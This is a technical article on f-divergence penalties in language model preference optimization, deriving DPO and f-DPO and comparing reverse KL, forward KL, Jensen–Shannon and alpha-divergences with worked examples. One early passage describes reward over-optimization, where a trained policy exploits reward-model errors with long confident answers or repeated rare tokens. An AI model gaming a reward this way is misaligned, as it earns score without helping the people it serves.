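# f-Divergence Penalties in Preference Optimization of Language Models

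## Reward maximization with a divergence penalty

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training. The model can already answer questions and follow instructions by this point, and training on comparisons between answers shifts it toward the ones people prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses, a scoring function rates them, and each update makes highly rated responses more probable.

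Most versions also penalize the model for departing from a frozen copy of itself saved before this stage of training. The penalty is a divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are the same and positive when they differ. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most RLHF implementations use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL is one of a family called the f-divergences, and researchers have tried several others in its place, often hoping to keep the model's answers more varied.

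In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written π. The frozen copy is the reference policy, π_ref. Each assigns a probability, π(y|x) or π_ref(y|x), to every possible response y to a prompt x. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

### Preference pairs and the learned reward

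The data are triplets: a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. A person, or increasingly another language model, has compared the two responses and picked the winner. Training needs numbers rather than verdicts, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that item i beats item j to i's share of their combined strength. With strengths written as exponentials of a reward r, this becomes

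P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 1 corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, and a gap of 3 to winning 95%. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give an equivalent interpretation in *Beyond Reverse KL*, in which the judge perceives each response's reward plus random Gumbel noise and picks the response with the larger sum. Because only the gap matters, adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged. Much of what follows depends on being able to shift rewards in this way.

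The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score for a prompt and response. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, usually in a single pass, since further passes tend to cause overfitting.

The resulting score only approximates human judgment, and a strong optimizer finds responses where the two disagree. Lambert's examples are long, confident responses that score well without being more helpful, and repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. This differs from overfitting because the policy gets better at earning reward even on new prompts, but the reward is not quite the right quantity to maximize. In a 2022 experiment that shows this pattern, Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training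 samples, gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the held-out one. Because both halves came from the same dataset, this test would miss any error the two reward models shared.

### The reverse KL solution, and DPO

The standard remedy is to maximize the reward minus a penalty:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β D(π, π_ref), with responses y drawn from π.

The penalty strength β sets how much additional reward is needed to offset a given increase in divergence from the reference. For each response, the density ratio u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) measures how much more likely training has made that response. The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), which is the average of log u over the policy's responses. It is convenient because the trainer only has to sample from the policy and subtract two log-probabilities.

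This objective has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into the average of r − β log u. Now define a new distribution by tilting the reference toward reward:

p(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the normalizing constant, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add to one. Substituting p into the objective gives

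E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖p).

The term with Z does not depend on the policy. The remaining KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is p.

When a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference, with rewards 1 and 0, setting β = 0.1 makes the better response e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. At β = 1 the factor is about 2.7.

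Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets around this by reading the solution backward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log u + β log Z(x).

Z depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the terms in Z cancel, and the negative log-likelihood of a preference pair becomes

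−log σ(β log u_w − β log u_l),

with u_w and u_l the density ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, no KL term appears in this loss; the constraint enters through the reference policy in the ratios. Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling, only the log-probabilities of responses already in the dataset. The quantity β log u acts as an implicit reward. The gradient is largest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly, and it raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

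DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds for the ideal solution, and practice departs from it. The DPO loss depends only on a difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so the probabilities of both can fall as long as the rejected one falls further, which Lambert describes as a known weakness. Lambert also reports that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in comparisons, though the choice of data often matters more than the choice of algorithm. The derivation of the DPO loss relies on the logarithm turning the factor Z into a separate additive term. With other divergences, a closed-form loss needs a different argument and does not always exist.

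### The f-divergence family

An f-divergence averages some function of the density ratio over the reference policy:

D_f(π, π_ref) = E[f(u)], with y drawn from π_ref.

The generator f must be convex and satisfy f(1) = 0. These conditions ensure that the divergence, which is the average of f(u) under the reference, is never negative. Here u is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, and its average under the reference is 1 because the policy's probabilities sum to one. Since f is convex, the average of f(u) is at least f of the average of u, so it is at least f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL, because weighting log u by u turns an average over the reference into an average over the policy.

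The table gives the generators in the form that Wang and colleagues use. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) gives the same generators for reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon (JS) and total variation (TV). Forward KL is KL(π_ref‖π), which swaps the arguments of reverse KL. The JS divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. TV is the probability mass that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The alpha-divergence is a one-parameter family that approaches reverse KL as α goes to 0 and forward KL as α goes to 1.

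| Divergence | f(u) | f'(u) | f' as u → 0 | f' as u → ∞ | f''(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | −∞ | +∞ | 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −∞ | 0 | 1 |
| JS | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | log 2 | 1/2 |
| Alpha, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α)/(α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | −∞ | 1/α | 1 |
| TV | half the absolute value of u − 1 | −1/2 below u = 1, 1/2 above | −1/2 | 1/2 | none (kink) |

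The derivative f' matters more than f because shifting a little probability onto a response changes the divergence at the rate f'(u) for that response. At the best policy, r − β f'(u) must be equal for all responses with nonzero probability; otherwise, moving probability from one to another would improve the objective.

This makes the limits in the table easy to interpret. Where f' falls to −∞ at u = 0, the marginal penalty for lowering a response's probability eventually exceeds any finite reward gain, so the best policy gives some probability, however small, to every response that the reference allows. Under TV the marginal penalty stays bounded, so the best policy can give a response zero probability. As u grows, the marginal penalty for making a response more likely rises without limit under reverse KL, though only logarithmically, and levels off under forward KL, JS and the alpha-divergence.

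The 0 in the forward KL row depends on the choice of generator and does not mean that large ratios go unpenalized. Adding c(u − 1) to a generator shifts f' everywhere by c but leaves the divergence unchanged, because u − 1 averages to zero. With the generator −log u + u − 1, for example, the forward KL limit is 1. Whether the limit is finite and how far it is from f'(1) are meaningful because they do not depend on this choice, but the value of the limit alone is not. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (Shannon, 2020) removes the ambiguity by requiring f'(1) = 0.

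Differences in naming cause more confusion than differences in constants. Shannon calls u log u "KL" and −log u "reverse KL", the opposite of the table. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016), a paper on training image generators, does the same. Its density ratio has the data distribution in the numerator and the model in the denominator, whereas here the model is in the numerator. Its alpha parameter likewise corresponds to 1 − α in the table.

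### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

The usual argument for replacing reverse KL concerns the variety of the model's outputs, and it is based on what happens when a simple model is fitted to a complicated distribution. Suppose the distribution p is an equal mixture of two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centered at −3 and +3, and the model π can only be a single bell curve. π cannot match p, so the best fit depends on the divergence.

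Under forward KL, KL(p‖π), the best fit is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2, wide enough to cover both peaks. Its divergence is 0.46, compared with 8.3 for a model placed on one peak with that peak's width. The single-peak model's divergence is high because forward KL averages log(p/π) over samples from p, and half of those come from the other peak, where the model has almost no probability and the logarithm is huge. The wide fit is flawed too, because its density is highest at 0, between the peaks, where it is about 28 times the density of p.

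Reverse KL, KL(π‖p), reverses the ranking, with the one-peak model scoring 0.69 and the wide one 0.94. The average now runs over samples from π, and a model that sits on one peak never produces a sample from the other, so missing it adds little. Samples in the valley add a lot. This is why reverse KL is called mode-seeking (a mode is a peak) and forward KL mass-covering. In a language model, the peaks would be different kinds of answer to one prompt, and Wang and colleagues offer mode-seeking as a reason RLHF reduces the diversity of responses.

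Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians under several divergences. The best fit had mean 1.01 and standard deviation 1.83 under forward KL, 1.31 and 1.75 under JS, and 1.58 and 1.63 under reverse KL. Compared with forward KL, reverse KL moved the fit to one side and narrowed it, but only moderately. The two-peaked example above shows an exaggerated effect because its peaks are so far apart.

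The effect also requires a model that cannot represent the distribution. In the same paper, neural networks trained on photographs of classrooms with three different objectives produced equally realistic images, and the researchers remark that differences arise only when the generator is not rich enough. Realism in a handful of samples is weak evidence about coverage, but the remark is relevant here because a large language model is far more flexible than a single bell curve.

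### Small departures and the meaning of β

Close to the reference policy, most of these differences vanish. Expand a smooth generator around u = 1:

f(u) ≈ f'(1)(u − 1) + ½ f''(1)(u − 1)².

Averaging over the reference removes the linear term, since u − 1 averages to zero. What remains is

D_f(π, π_ref) ≈ ½ f''(1) χ²(π, π_ref),

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of (u − 1)² under the reference. Every smooth f-divergence is therefore the same function of a small departure, up to the constant f''(1). *On f-Divergences* (2018) states the result as a limit: as two distributions approach each other, the ratio of D_f to χ² tends to f''(1)/2. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) notes that such divergences are also locally symmetric, meaning that swapping the two distributions makes no difference at this order. That is why forward and reverse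 KL share the same constant.

An example with two responses is enough to check this. Suppose the reference gives each response a probability of 50%. Moving the policy to 55% and 45% gives a reverse KL of 0.0050, a forward KL of 0.0050 and a JS of 0.0025. Moving it to 99% and 1% gives 0.64, 1.61 and 0.39, respectively. The approximation does not apply to TV, because TV's generator has a kink at u = 1. TV is 0.05 for the smaller move, ten times either KL, and shrinks in proportion to the size of the move rather than its square.

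With the generators in the table, f''(1) is 1 for both KLs and 1/2 for JS, so a JS penalty with β = 0.1 restrains small departures about as much as a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.05. An experiment that swaps the divergence but keeps β fixed therefore changes both the shape of the penalty and its strength. Doubling β for JS restores the match near the reference, but no multiplier restores it everywhere. In the example, JS is half of reverse KL after the small move and about 0.6 of it after the large one, while forward KL goes from equal to reverse KL to two and a half times as large.

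The name JS is used for divergences at two different scales. Shannon points out that f''(1) is 1/4 in the conventional definition, which puts a factor of one half on each of its two KL terms. This is half the value for the generator in the table. *f-GAN* gives the conventional formula beside the doubled generator. Anyone who copies a β from one codebase to another has to check which version it multiplies. Shannon proposes rescaling every smooth divergence so that f''(1) = 1, which makes them agree for small departures.

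The local result also predicts when the choice of divergence will matter for the trained policy. If β is large compared with the spread of rewards, the policy stays close to the reference and the price condition gives

u ≈ 1 + (r − r̄)/(β f''(1)),

where r̄ is the average reward under the reference. With β matched, every smooth divergence then leads to nearly the same policy. With a small β, some responses become many times more or less likely than before, and the behavior of f' at the extremes takes over.

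### A penalty toward the reference or a distance to a target

So far, the divergence has been a penalty that limits how far the reward can pull the policy from π_ref. A divergence can also measure the distance from the policy to an explicit target distribution p. Training then minimizes D_f(π, p), and the reward, if there is one, appears only inside p. The two uses are easy to confuse because they coincide for reverse KL. By the identity above, maximizing reward with a reverse KL penalty is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence to the tilted distribution p.

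For other divergences, the two objectives are not equivalent. Changing the divergence in the penalty changes which policy is best, while the policy that minimizes the distance to a fixed target p is still p under any of these divergences, as long as the model can represent it. Go and colleagues make this point and add that the choice of distance may still matter, because the model may be unable to reach the target, as in the two-peaked example, and because some divergences may be easier to minimize by gradient descent.

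The target can also be defined without a learned reward. Go and colleagues use one that multiplies a pretrained model's probabilities by 1 if a text passes some check, such as containing no curse word, and by 0 if it fails. A language model always gives forbidden texts some probability, so u is infinite for them when p is the denominator. The divergence then gains an extra term equal to the limit of f' at infinity, listed in the second-to-last column of the table, times the total probability the model gives to forbidden texts. This term is infinite for reverse KL, while forward KL, JS and TV remain finite provided the model covers the target.

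Forward KL can lead to very different policies when used as a penalty and when used as a distance to a target, as the example with two equally likely responses and rewards 1 and 0 shows. At β = 0.1, a reverse KL penalty leaves the worse response with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, while a forward KL penalty leaves it with about 1 in 21. If the reverse KL solution is instead kept as the target p and forward KL is used only as the distance to it, the best policy is p itself, so the worse response again has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Forward KL is mass-covering in both uses, but it covers the mass of the reference when used as a penalty and the mass of p when used as a distance. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* criticizes the mode-seeking picture on the grounds that the target depends on the reward, reference and penalty.

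## How f-DPO turns a divergence into a preference loss

Z(x) cancels in DPO because of the logarithm. With other divergences, the same manipulation appears to leave Z(x) inside a function and prevent it from cancelling. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with a method they called f-DPO. They showed that under reverse KL, forward KL, JS and the alpha-divergences with α between 0 and 1, the reward of a response equals β f'(u) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels as log Z(x) does in DPO. TV and chi-squared do not meet the conditions of the proof.

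### The constrained problem

Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The task is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the sums run over all responses. There are two constraints: the probabilities must sum to one, and none may be negative. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a number to each constraint and adds the constraints to the objective:

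L = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ(Σ π(y) − 1) + Σ μ(y) π(y).

The sum-to-one constraint applies to the prompt as a whole, so it has a single multiplier λ. Each response has its own nonnegativity constraint and therefore its own multiplier μ(y), which cannot be negative. (Wang and colleagues write α(y) for μ(y), which invites confusion with the alpha-divergence.)

The reward term is linear in the probabilities and the penalty is convex, so any local maximum is also global. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the "set the derivative to zero" rule to problems with inequality constraints, then characterize the best policy. The derivation relies mainly on two of them.

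The first is stationarity: the derivative of L with respect to each π(y) must be zero. In the penalty, the factor π_ref(y) in front of f cancels the 1/π_ref(y) that comes from differentiating inside it, which leaves

r(y) − β f'(u) − λ + μ(y) = 0.

The second is complementary slackness, μ(y) π(y) = 0. For each response, either the probability is zero or the multiplier is.

Solving the stationarity condition for the reward gives

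r(y) = β f'(u) + λ − μ(y).

Comparing two responses cancels λ, but μ(y_w) and μ(y_l) may differ and can't be determined from the training data. A usable loss therefore requires every μ(y) to be zero. By complementary slackness, this holds if the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability.

### Why no probability reaches zero

When f' falls to −∞ at u = 0, a policy that gives any response zero probability cannot be optimal. Moving a tiny amount of probability to that response would reduce its penalty by more than it could worsen the rest of the objective.

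Every probability is therefore positive, every μ(y) is zero, and

r(x, y) = β f'(u) + λ(x).

This is the central theorem of f-DPO. Wang and colleagues state its conditions slightly differently: the reference must give every valid response a positive probability, f' must be invertible, and 0 must lie outside the domain of f'. The last condition is equivalent to requiring that f'(u) go to −∞ as u approaches 0 from above. Because f is convex, f' never decreases as u grows, so as u approaches 0, f'(u) either approaches a finite value, which is then the derivative at 0, or goes to −∞. In *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026) state the limit directly and prove that every action has positive probability when the set of actions is finite, noting that a zero probability would require an infinite multiplier.

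The slope of f at zero matters, not its value. f(0) is 0 for reverse KL and log 2 for JS, so a response with zero probability adds only a finite amount to either divergence. For forward KL, f(u) = −log u is itself infinite at zero, so such a response makes the divergence infinite. The requirement that the reference model give every response nonzero probability is easy to meet, because the softmax that produces a language model's token probabilities never outputs an exact zero.

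Later work has reused the theorem with little change. Wang's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models with Human Preferences*, repeats the statement and the proof. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to image generators, with the text prompt as x and the generated image as y.

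### Where the normalizing constant goes

Solving the same equation for the policy instead of the reward gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (f')⁻¹((r(x, y) − λ(x))/β),

where (f')⁻¹ is the inverse function of f' and λ(x) takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. It plays the part of Z(x), but it is subtracted from the reward inside the inverse, while Z(x) divides the result from outside.

For reverse KL the two are interchangeable. The inverse of log u + 1 is an exponential, and

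exp((r − λ)/β − 1) = exp(r/β) × exp(−λ/β − 1).

The second factor is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it is the normalizer 1/Z, with λ = β(log Z − 1). Only an exponential turns subtraction in its argument into division of its values. For forward KL, JS and the alpha-divergences, the inverse of f′ is not an exponential, so λ(x) cannot be factored out and must stay inside the inverse.

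Before reaching this form, Wang and colleagues write a version for any divergence with Z outside the inverse, π = π_ref (f')⁻¹(r/β)/Z. They object to it because Z would not cancel in the loss. For divergences other than reverse KL, it also generally fails to give the best policy, which is a worse problem. Take three responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and use forward KL with β = 1. Here f'(u) = −1/u, and its inverse, −1/s, is positive only for negative s, so the rewards first have to be shifted below zero. Subtracting 3 from each gives the policy (0.36, 0.43, 0.21), while subtracting 4 gives (0.41, 0.43, 0.16), even though subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the best policy.

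The best policy cannot depend on that choice, because adding a constant to every reward raises the objective by the same amount for every policy. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, prove this invariance for the form with λ(x) inside, where a shift in the rewards produces an equal shift in λ(x) and the two cancel. For the three responses, the correct policy is (0.225, 0.327, 0.448), and the outside version reproduces it only if the subtracted constant equals λ, about 2.22.

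Finding λ(x) is simple when the responses can be listed. The total probability

Σ π_ref(y|x) (f')⁻¹((r(x, y) − λ)/β)

falls steadily as λ rises, so exactly one value makes it equal to 1, and repeatedly halving an interval finds it. The response with the highest reward must have a density ratio of at least 1, since the ratios average to 1 and rise with reward. Its ratio also cannot exceed 1/π_ref. In the forward KL example, this puts λ between 2.1 and 3. Labbi and colleagues give a general interval of this kind. Their table of closed-form policies has one trap: the exponent in the JS formula is twice what the generator printed beside it implies, and fits the conventional JS divergence, which is half as large.

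Before f-DPO, *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) derived such inverses for alpha-divergences in reinforcement learning. In the convention used here, u = (1 − α(r − λ)/β)^(−1/α), so the density ratio follows a power law in the reward instead of an exponential. A language model has too many possible responses for λ(x) to be computed this way. f-DPO does not need λ(x), because it only converts the policy's density ratios to rewards.

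### An example with three responses

The same three responses, labeled A, B and C, show how the solutions differ. Because f''(1) is 1/2 for JS, setting its β to 2 makes all the penalties in the table agree for small departures from the reference.

| Penalty | β | λ | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no training | – | – | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | −0.156 | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 |
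| Alpha, α = 1/2 | 1 | 1.017 | 0.220 | 0.393 | 0.387 |
| JS | 2 | 1.051 | 0.210 | 0.380 | 0.410 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 2.223 | 0.225 | 0.327 | 0.448 |

The forward KL row is easy to check by hand. Since u = 1/(λ − r), the condition that the probabilities sum to one is

0.5/λ + 0.4/(λ − 1) + 0.1/(λ − 2) = 1,

and λ = 2.223 satisfies it. Going backward, the density ratios are 0.450, 0.818 and 4.48, and −1/u is −2.22, −1.22 and −0.22. These values are one apart, just like the original rewards, so the policy contains all the information about rewards that a comparison can reveal.

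Forward KL puts the most probability on the top response here, despite its reputation for spreading probability widely, because its slope is bounded for growing ratios. As C's ratio rises from 1 toward infinity, the marginal penalty β f'(u) rises by at most 1 under forward KL, 1.39 under JS and 2 under the alpha-divergence. Under reverse KL it rises without limit. The lower the limit, the more probability C receives. Most of C's extra probability comes from B. B's reward is above the reference average of 0.6, and reverse KL raises its probability, but the other three penalties lower it. A's probability is between 0.21 and 0.23 under all four penalties.

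This ranking holds at moderate values of β and reverses at small ones. With every β in the table divided by ten, C receives 0.9998 under reverse KL, 0.998 under JS, 0.981 under the alpha-divergence and 0.936 under forward KL. C now has nearly all the probability, so how much A and B keep depends on the behavior of f' near zero. As u approaches zero, −1/u falls much faster than log u, so forward KL still gives A a probability of 2.5%, while reverse KL gives it about one in 100 million. Forward KL's mass-covering behavior is its tendency to keep probability on the worse responses, and it appears only when the reward is strong enough to push that probability toward zero.

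### The losses

Putting r = β f'(u) + λ(x) into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for one preference pair:

−log σ(β f'(u_w) − β f'(u_l)).

The table writes it out for each divergence. The implicit rewards omit constants, which cancel between the two responses.

| Divergence | Implicit reward | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | β log u | −log σ(β log u_w − β log u_l) |
| Forward KL | −β/u | −log σ(β/u_l − β/u_w) |
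| JS | β log(u/(1 + u)) | −log σ(β log(u_w/(1 + u_w)) − β log(u_l/(1 + u_l))) |
| Alpha, 0 < α < 1 | −(β/α) u^(−α) | −log σ((β/α)(u_l^(−α) − u_w^(−α))) |

The reverse KL row is ordinary DPO.

f-DPO follows the same training procedure as DPO and changes only the function applied to the density ratios. Wang and colleagues point out that f-DPO adds no hyperparameters, although the alpha-divergence requires choosing α. The forward KL and alpha losses use powers of u rather than its logarithm, and these powers can become extreme for long responses.

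The ceiling on f' under forward KL, JS and the alpha-divergences also limits how training can reduce the loss. Suppose that people prefer one response 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of log 9, or about 2.2, and that β is 0.1. Under reverse KL, the ratio u_w/u_l must reach 9^10, about 3.5 billion, and training can achieve this by raising the chosen response's probability, lowering the rejected one's, or both. Under forward KL, the gap cannot exceed β/u_l, so the rejected response must fall below about 1/22 of its reference probability no matter how much the chosen one rises. If the chosen response's probability stays the same, the rejected one only has to fall to about 1/23 of its reference probability.

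Under JS, as under forward KL, the implicit reward has a ceiling, so the margin has to come from lowering the rejected response's ratio u. Near zero, the reward behaves like β log u, as it does under reverse KL, so u must again fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The same β and preference data can therefore call for policies at very different distances from the reference.

### Divergences that fail the condition

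TV fails because its f' has no inverse. The derivative takes only two values, −1/2 below u = 1 and 1/2 above, so a density ratio of 2 corresponds to the same reward as a ratio of 2,000. If the loss used this f', the difference between the two implicit rewards could only be β, 0 or −β. Small changes in the policy would change the loss only where a ratio crosses 1, so the gradient would be zero everywhere else and gradient descent could not improve the policy.

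Chi-squared, with f(u) = (u − 1)², has an invertible derivative, 2(u − 1), but this equals −2 at u = 0 instead of falling to −∞, so the best policy may give a response zero probability. In the three-response example, this happens at β = 0.25, where A gets zero probability, B 0.64 and C 0.36. Any reward for A up to 0.2 would have produced the same policy, so A's reward can't be recovered from it. The formula β f'(u) + λ gives 0.2, but the true reward is 0. The difference is the multiplier μ(A), which must be eliminated for the theorem to hold.

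At β = 0.5 the chi-squared solution is (0.20, 0.56, 0.24). All three responses have nonzero probability, and the formula recovers their rewards correctly. When the condition fails, then, whether the formula is correct depends on β and on the rewards, which are unknown when training starts. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives a general solution for strictly convex generators, whether or not the condition holds. A response has zero probability when (r − λ)/β is at or below the limit of f' at zero, and the usual inverse applies otherwise.

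*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes χPO, a method that adds reverse KL to the chi-squared penalty. Its generator is ½(u − 1)² + u log u, with derivative u + log u. The logarithm takes the derivative to −∞ at zero, so the theorem applies again, while the term u penalizes large ratios much more heavily than reverse KL does. Wu and colleagues list a similar mixture, with a chi-squared term twice as large, among the divergences that satisfy the condition.

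### How strongly the loss pushes each response

The f-DPO losses also differ in how they divide their effort between the chosen and the rejected response. Write m for the margin β f'(u_w) − β f'(u_l), so that the loss is −log σ(m). Its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). Raising log π(y|x) by a small amount raises u by u times that amount, and therefore raises β f'(u) by β u f''(u) times that amount. One step of gradient descent moves the model's parameters in the direction

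β σ(−m) [u_w f''(u_w) ∇log π(y_w|x) − u_l f''(u_l) ∇log π(y_l|x)],

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. The factor β σ(−m) is common to both responses and shrinks once the margin is large. The weight u f''(u) determines how hard the loss pushes each one. The table evaluates it at several density ratios, with JS doubled to match the others at u = 1.

| Divergence | u f''(u) | u = 0.01 | u = 0.1 | u = 1 | u = 10 |
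|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| JS (doubled) | 1/(1 + u) | 1.98 | 1.82 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Alpha, α = 1/2 | u^(−α) | 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Forward KL | 1/u | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

DPO always gives both responses the same weight. Under the other three divergences, the weight on a preferred response shrinks as its probability rises above the reference, and the weight on a rejected response grows as its probability falls. When the preferred response has ten times its reference probability and the rejected one has a tenth of its own, the rejected response gets 10 times the weight of the preferred one under JS and the alpha-divergence with α = 1/2, and 100 times under forward KL. Of these three, only JS has a bounded weight, which never exceeds twice its value at u = 1, even for a response that has almost disappeared.

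Sun and colleagues analyze the same losses but differentiate with respect to the density ratios, which gives weights of f''(u) without the factor u. Even under reverse KL, these weights make the preferred response's gradient smaller than the rejected one's by a factor of u_l/u_w. This imbalance comes from the choice of variable. A language model's training gradients are gradients of log-probabilities, and for these the two weights under reverse KL are equal.

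*InfoPO* (2025) has a similar problem. It concludes from the DPO gradient that the rejected response's part becomes extremely large as that response's probability approaches zero. The argument divides the gradient of the probability by the probability, but that gradient is proportional to the probability, so the two small numbers cancel. For a single token, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the softmax layer's inputs has a length of at most √2. A milder imbalance remains, because this gradient still shrinks toward zero for a nearly certain token and stays close to full size for an unlikely one.

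Under forward KL, the weight on a rejected response grows without limit as its probability falls, but the common factor σ(−m) eventually outweighs it. Suppose β = 0.1 and the chosen response stays at its reference probability. When the rejected response has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, the total push on it is 0.29 under forward KL and 0.044 under reverse KL. When it has fallen to a hundredth, the push is 0.0005 under forward KL and 0.039 under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore pushes the rejected response down hard at first and then almost stops, because the β/u_l term has made m large, while reverse KL pushes gently for much longer.

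The weights also affect whether the probabilities of both responses fall together, a known weakness of DPO. Suppose the two responses begin with the same sentence. The gradients for that sentence are identical, so the net push on it is proportional to the difference between the two weights. Under reverse KL the difference is zero, so the shared opening gets no push. Under JS, the alpha-divergence or forward KL, the rejected response has the larger weight once the policy ranks the pair correctly, so the loss pushes the shared opening down. On an individual pair, a joint decline also raises the margin more under these three divergences than under DPO's reverse KL. If u_w falls from 1 to 0.1 and u_l from 0.5 to 0.05, the margin stays at 0.69β under reverse KL, but it rises from 0.41β to 0.65β under JS and from β to 10β under forward KL.

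The mixed chi-squared penalty of χPO has the opposite effect. Its weight is 1 + u, which is larger for the preferred response once the pair is ranked correctly. The same tenfold fall in both probabilities reduces its margin from 1.19β to 0.74β, so the loss penalizes the decline.

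## What f-DPO measured: accuracy, diversity and calibration

Each f-DPO loss changes the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses differently, so the same preference pairs should produce different models under different divergences. Wang and colleagues tested this on movie reviews and dialogue. In dialogue, the model trained with reverse KL ranked held-out pairs most accurately, and the one trained with forward KL produced the most varied text. But the forward KL model ranked pairs barely better than chance, so its text may have been varied because the model learned little from preference training and kept most of its original variety.

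### Sentiment, and where PPO applies the penalty

In the first task, the policy, GPT-2-large, received the beginning of a review from the IMDB dataset and had to continue it in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier called SiEBERT supplied the reward. Because the classifier can score any text, Wang and colleagues could plot the reward each method achieved at each distance from the reference policy.

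The baseline was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. PPO trained directly on the classifier's score, with β at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. f-DPO used β = 0.1 and learned only from preference pairs, yet it achieved higher reward than PPO at a given divergence. Among the f-DPO models, entropy, a measure of variety, was lowest under reverse KL, followed by JS, the alpha-divergence and forward KL.

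PPO's results also depended on where the divergence was applied. The conventional method subtracts a penalty from the reward of each sampled response. For reverse KL the penalty is β log u. For other f-divergences it is β f(u)/u, where dividing by u corrects for drawing responses from the policy instead of the reference. This penalty made training unstable with forward KL or JS. Wang and colleagues then left the reward unchanged and added the divergence to the training loss as a separate term. This version did better under forward KL, JS and the alpha-divergence, and they used it as the PPO baseline afterward.

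The f-DPO paper attributes the instability to the size of the penalties. PPO uses a second model, the critic, to predict the reward, and if the reward includes the penalty, the critic must predict that too. When a response's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its value under the reference model, the penalty f(u)/u is −4.6 under reverse KL, 64 under JS and 461 under forward KL. The policy rarely samples such responses, so the critic is trained mostly on small penalties, with an occasional very large one.

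Their explanation leaves out a second problem. During an update, PPO treats the penalty as a fixed score and lowers the probability of responses that score badly. This is the wrong way to reduce most divergences, because the penalty changes with the policy. Chiang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training*, derive the exact gradient for single tokens, and the same steps work for whole responses. Each sampled response's log-probability gradient should be weighted by f'(u), not f(u)/u. The table compares the two weights. A positive weight lowers the response's probability, and a negative weight raises it. The exact weights are shifted to be zero at u = 1, which does not change the gradient on average.

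| Divergence | Weight | u = 0.01 | u = 0.1 | u = 1 | u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | In the reward | −4.6 | −2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Reverse KL | Exact | −4.6 | −2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| JS | In the reward | 64 | 4.3 | 0 | 0.43 |
| JS | Exact | −3.9 | −1.7 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Forward KL | In the reward | 461 | 23 | 0 | −0.23 |
| Forward KL | Exact | −99 | −9 | 0 | 0.9 |

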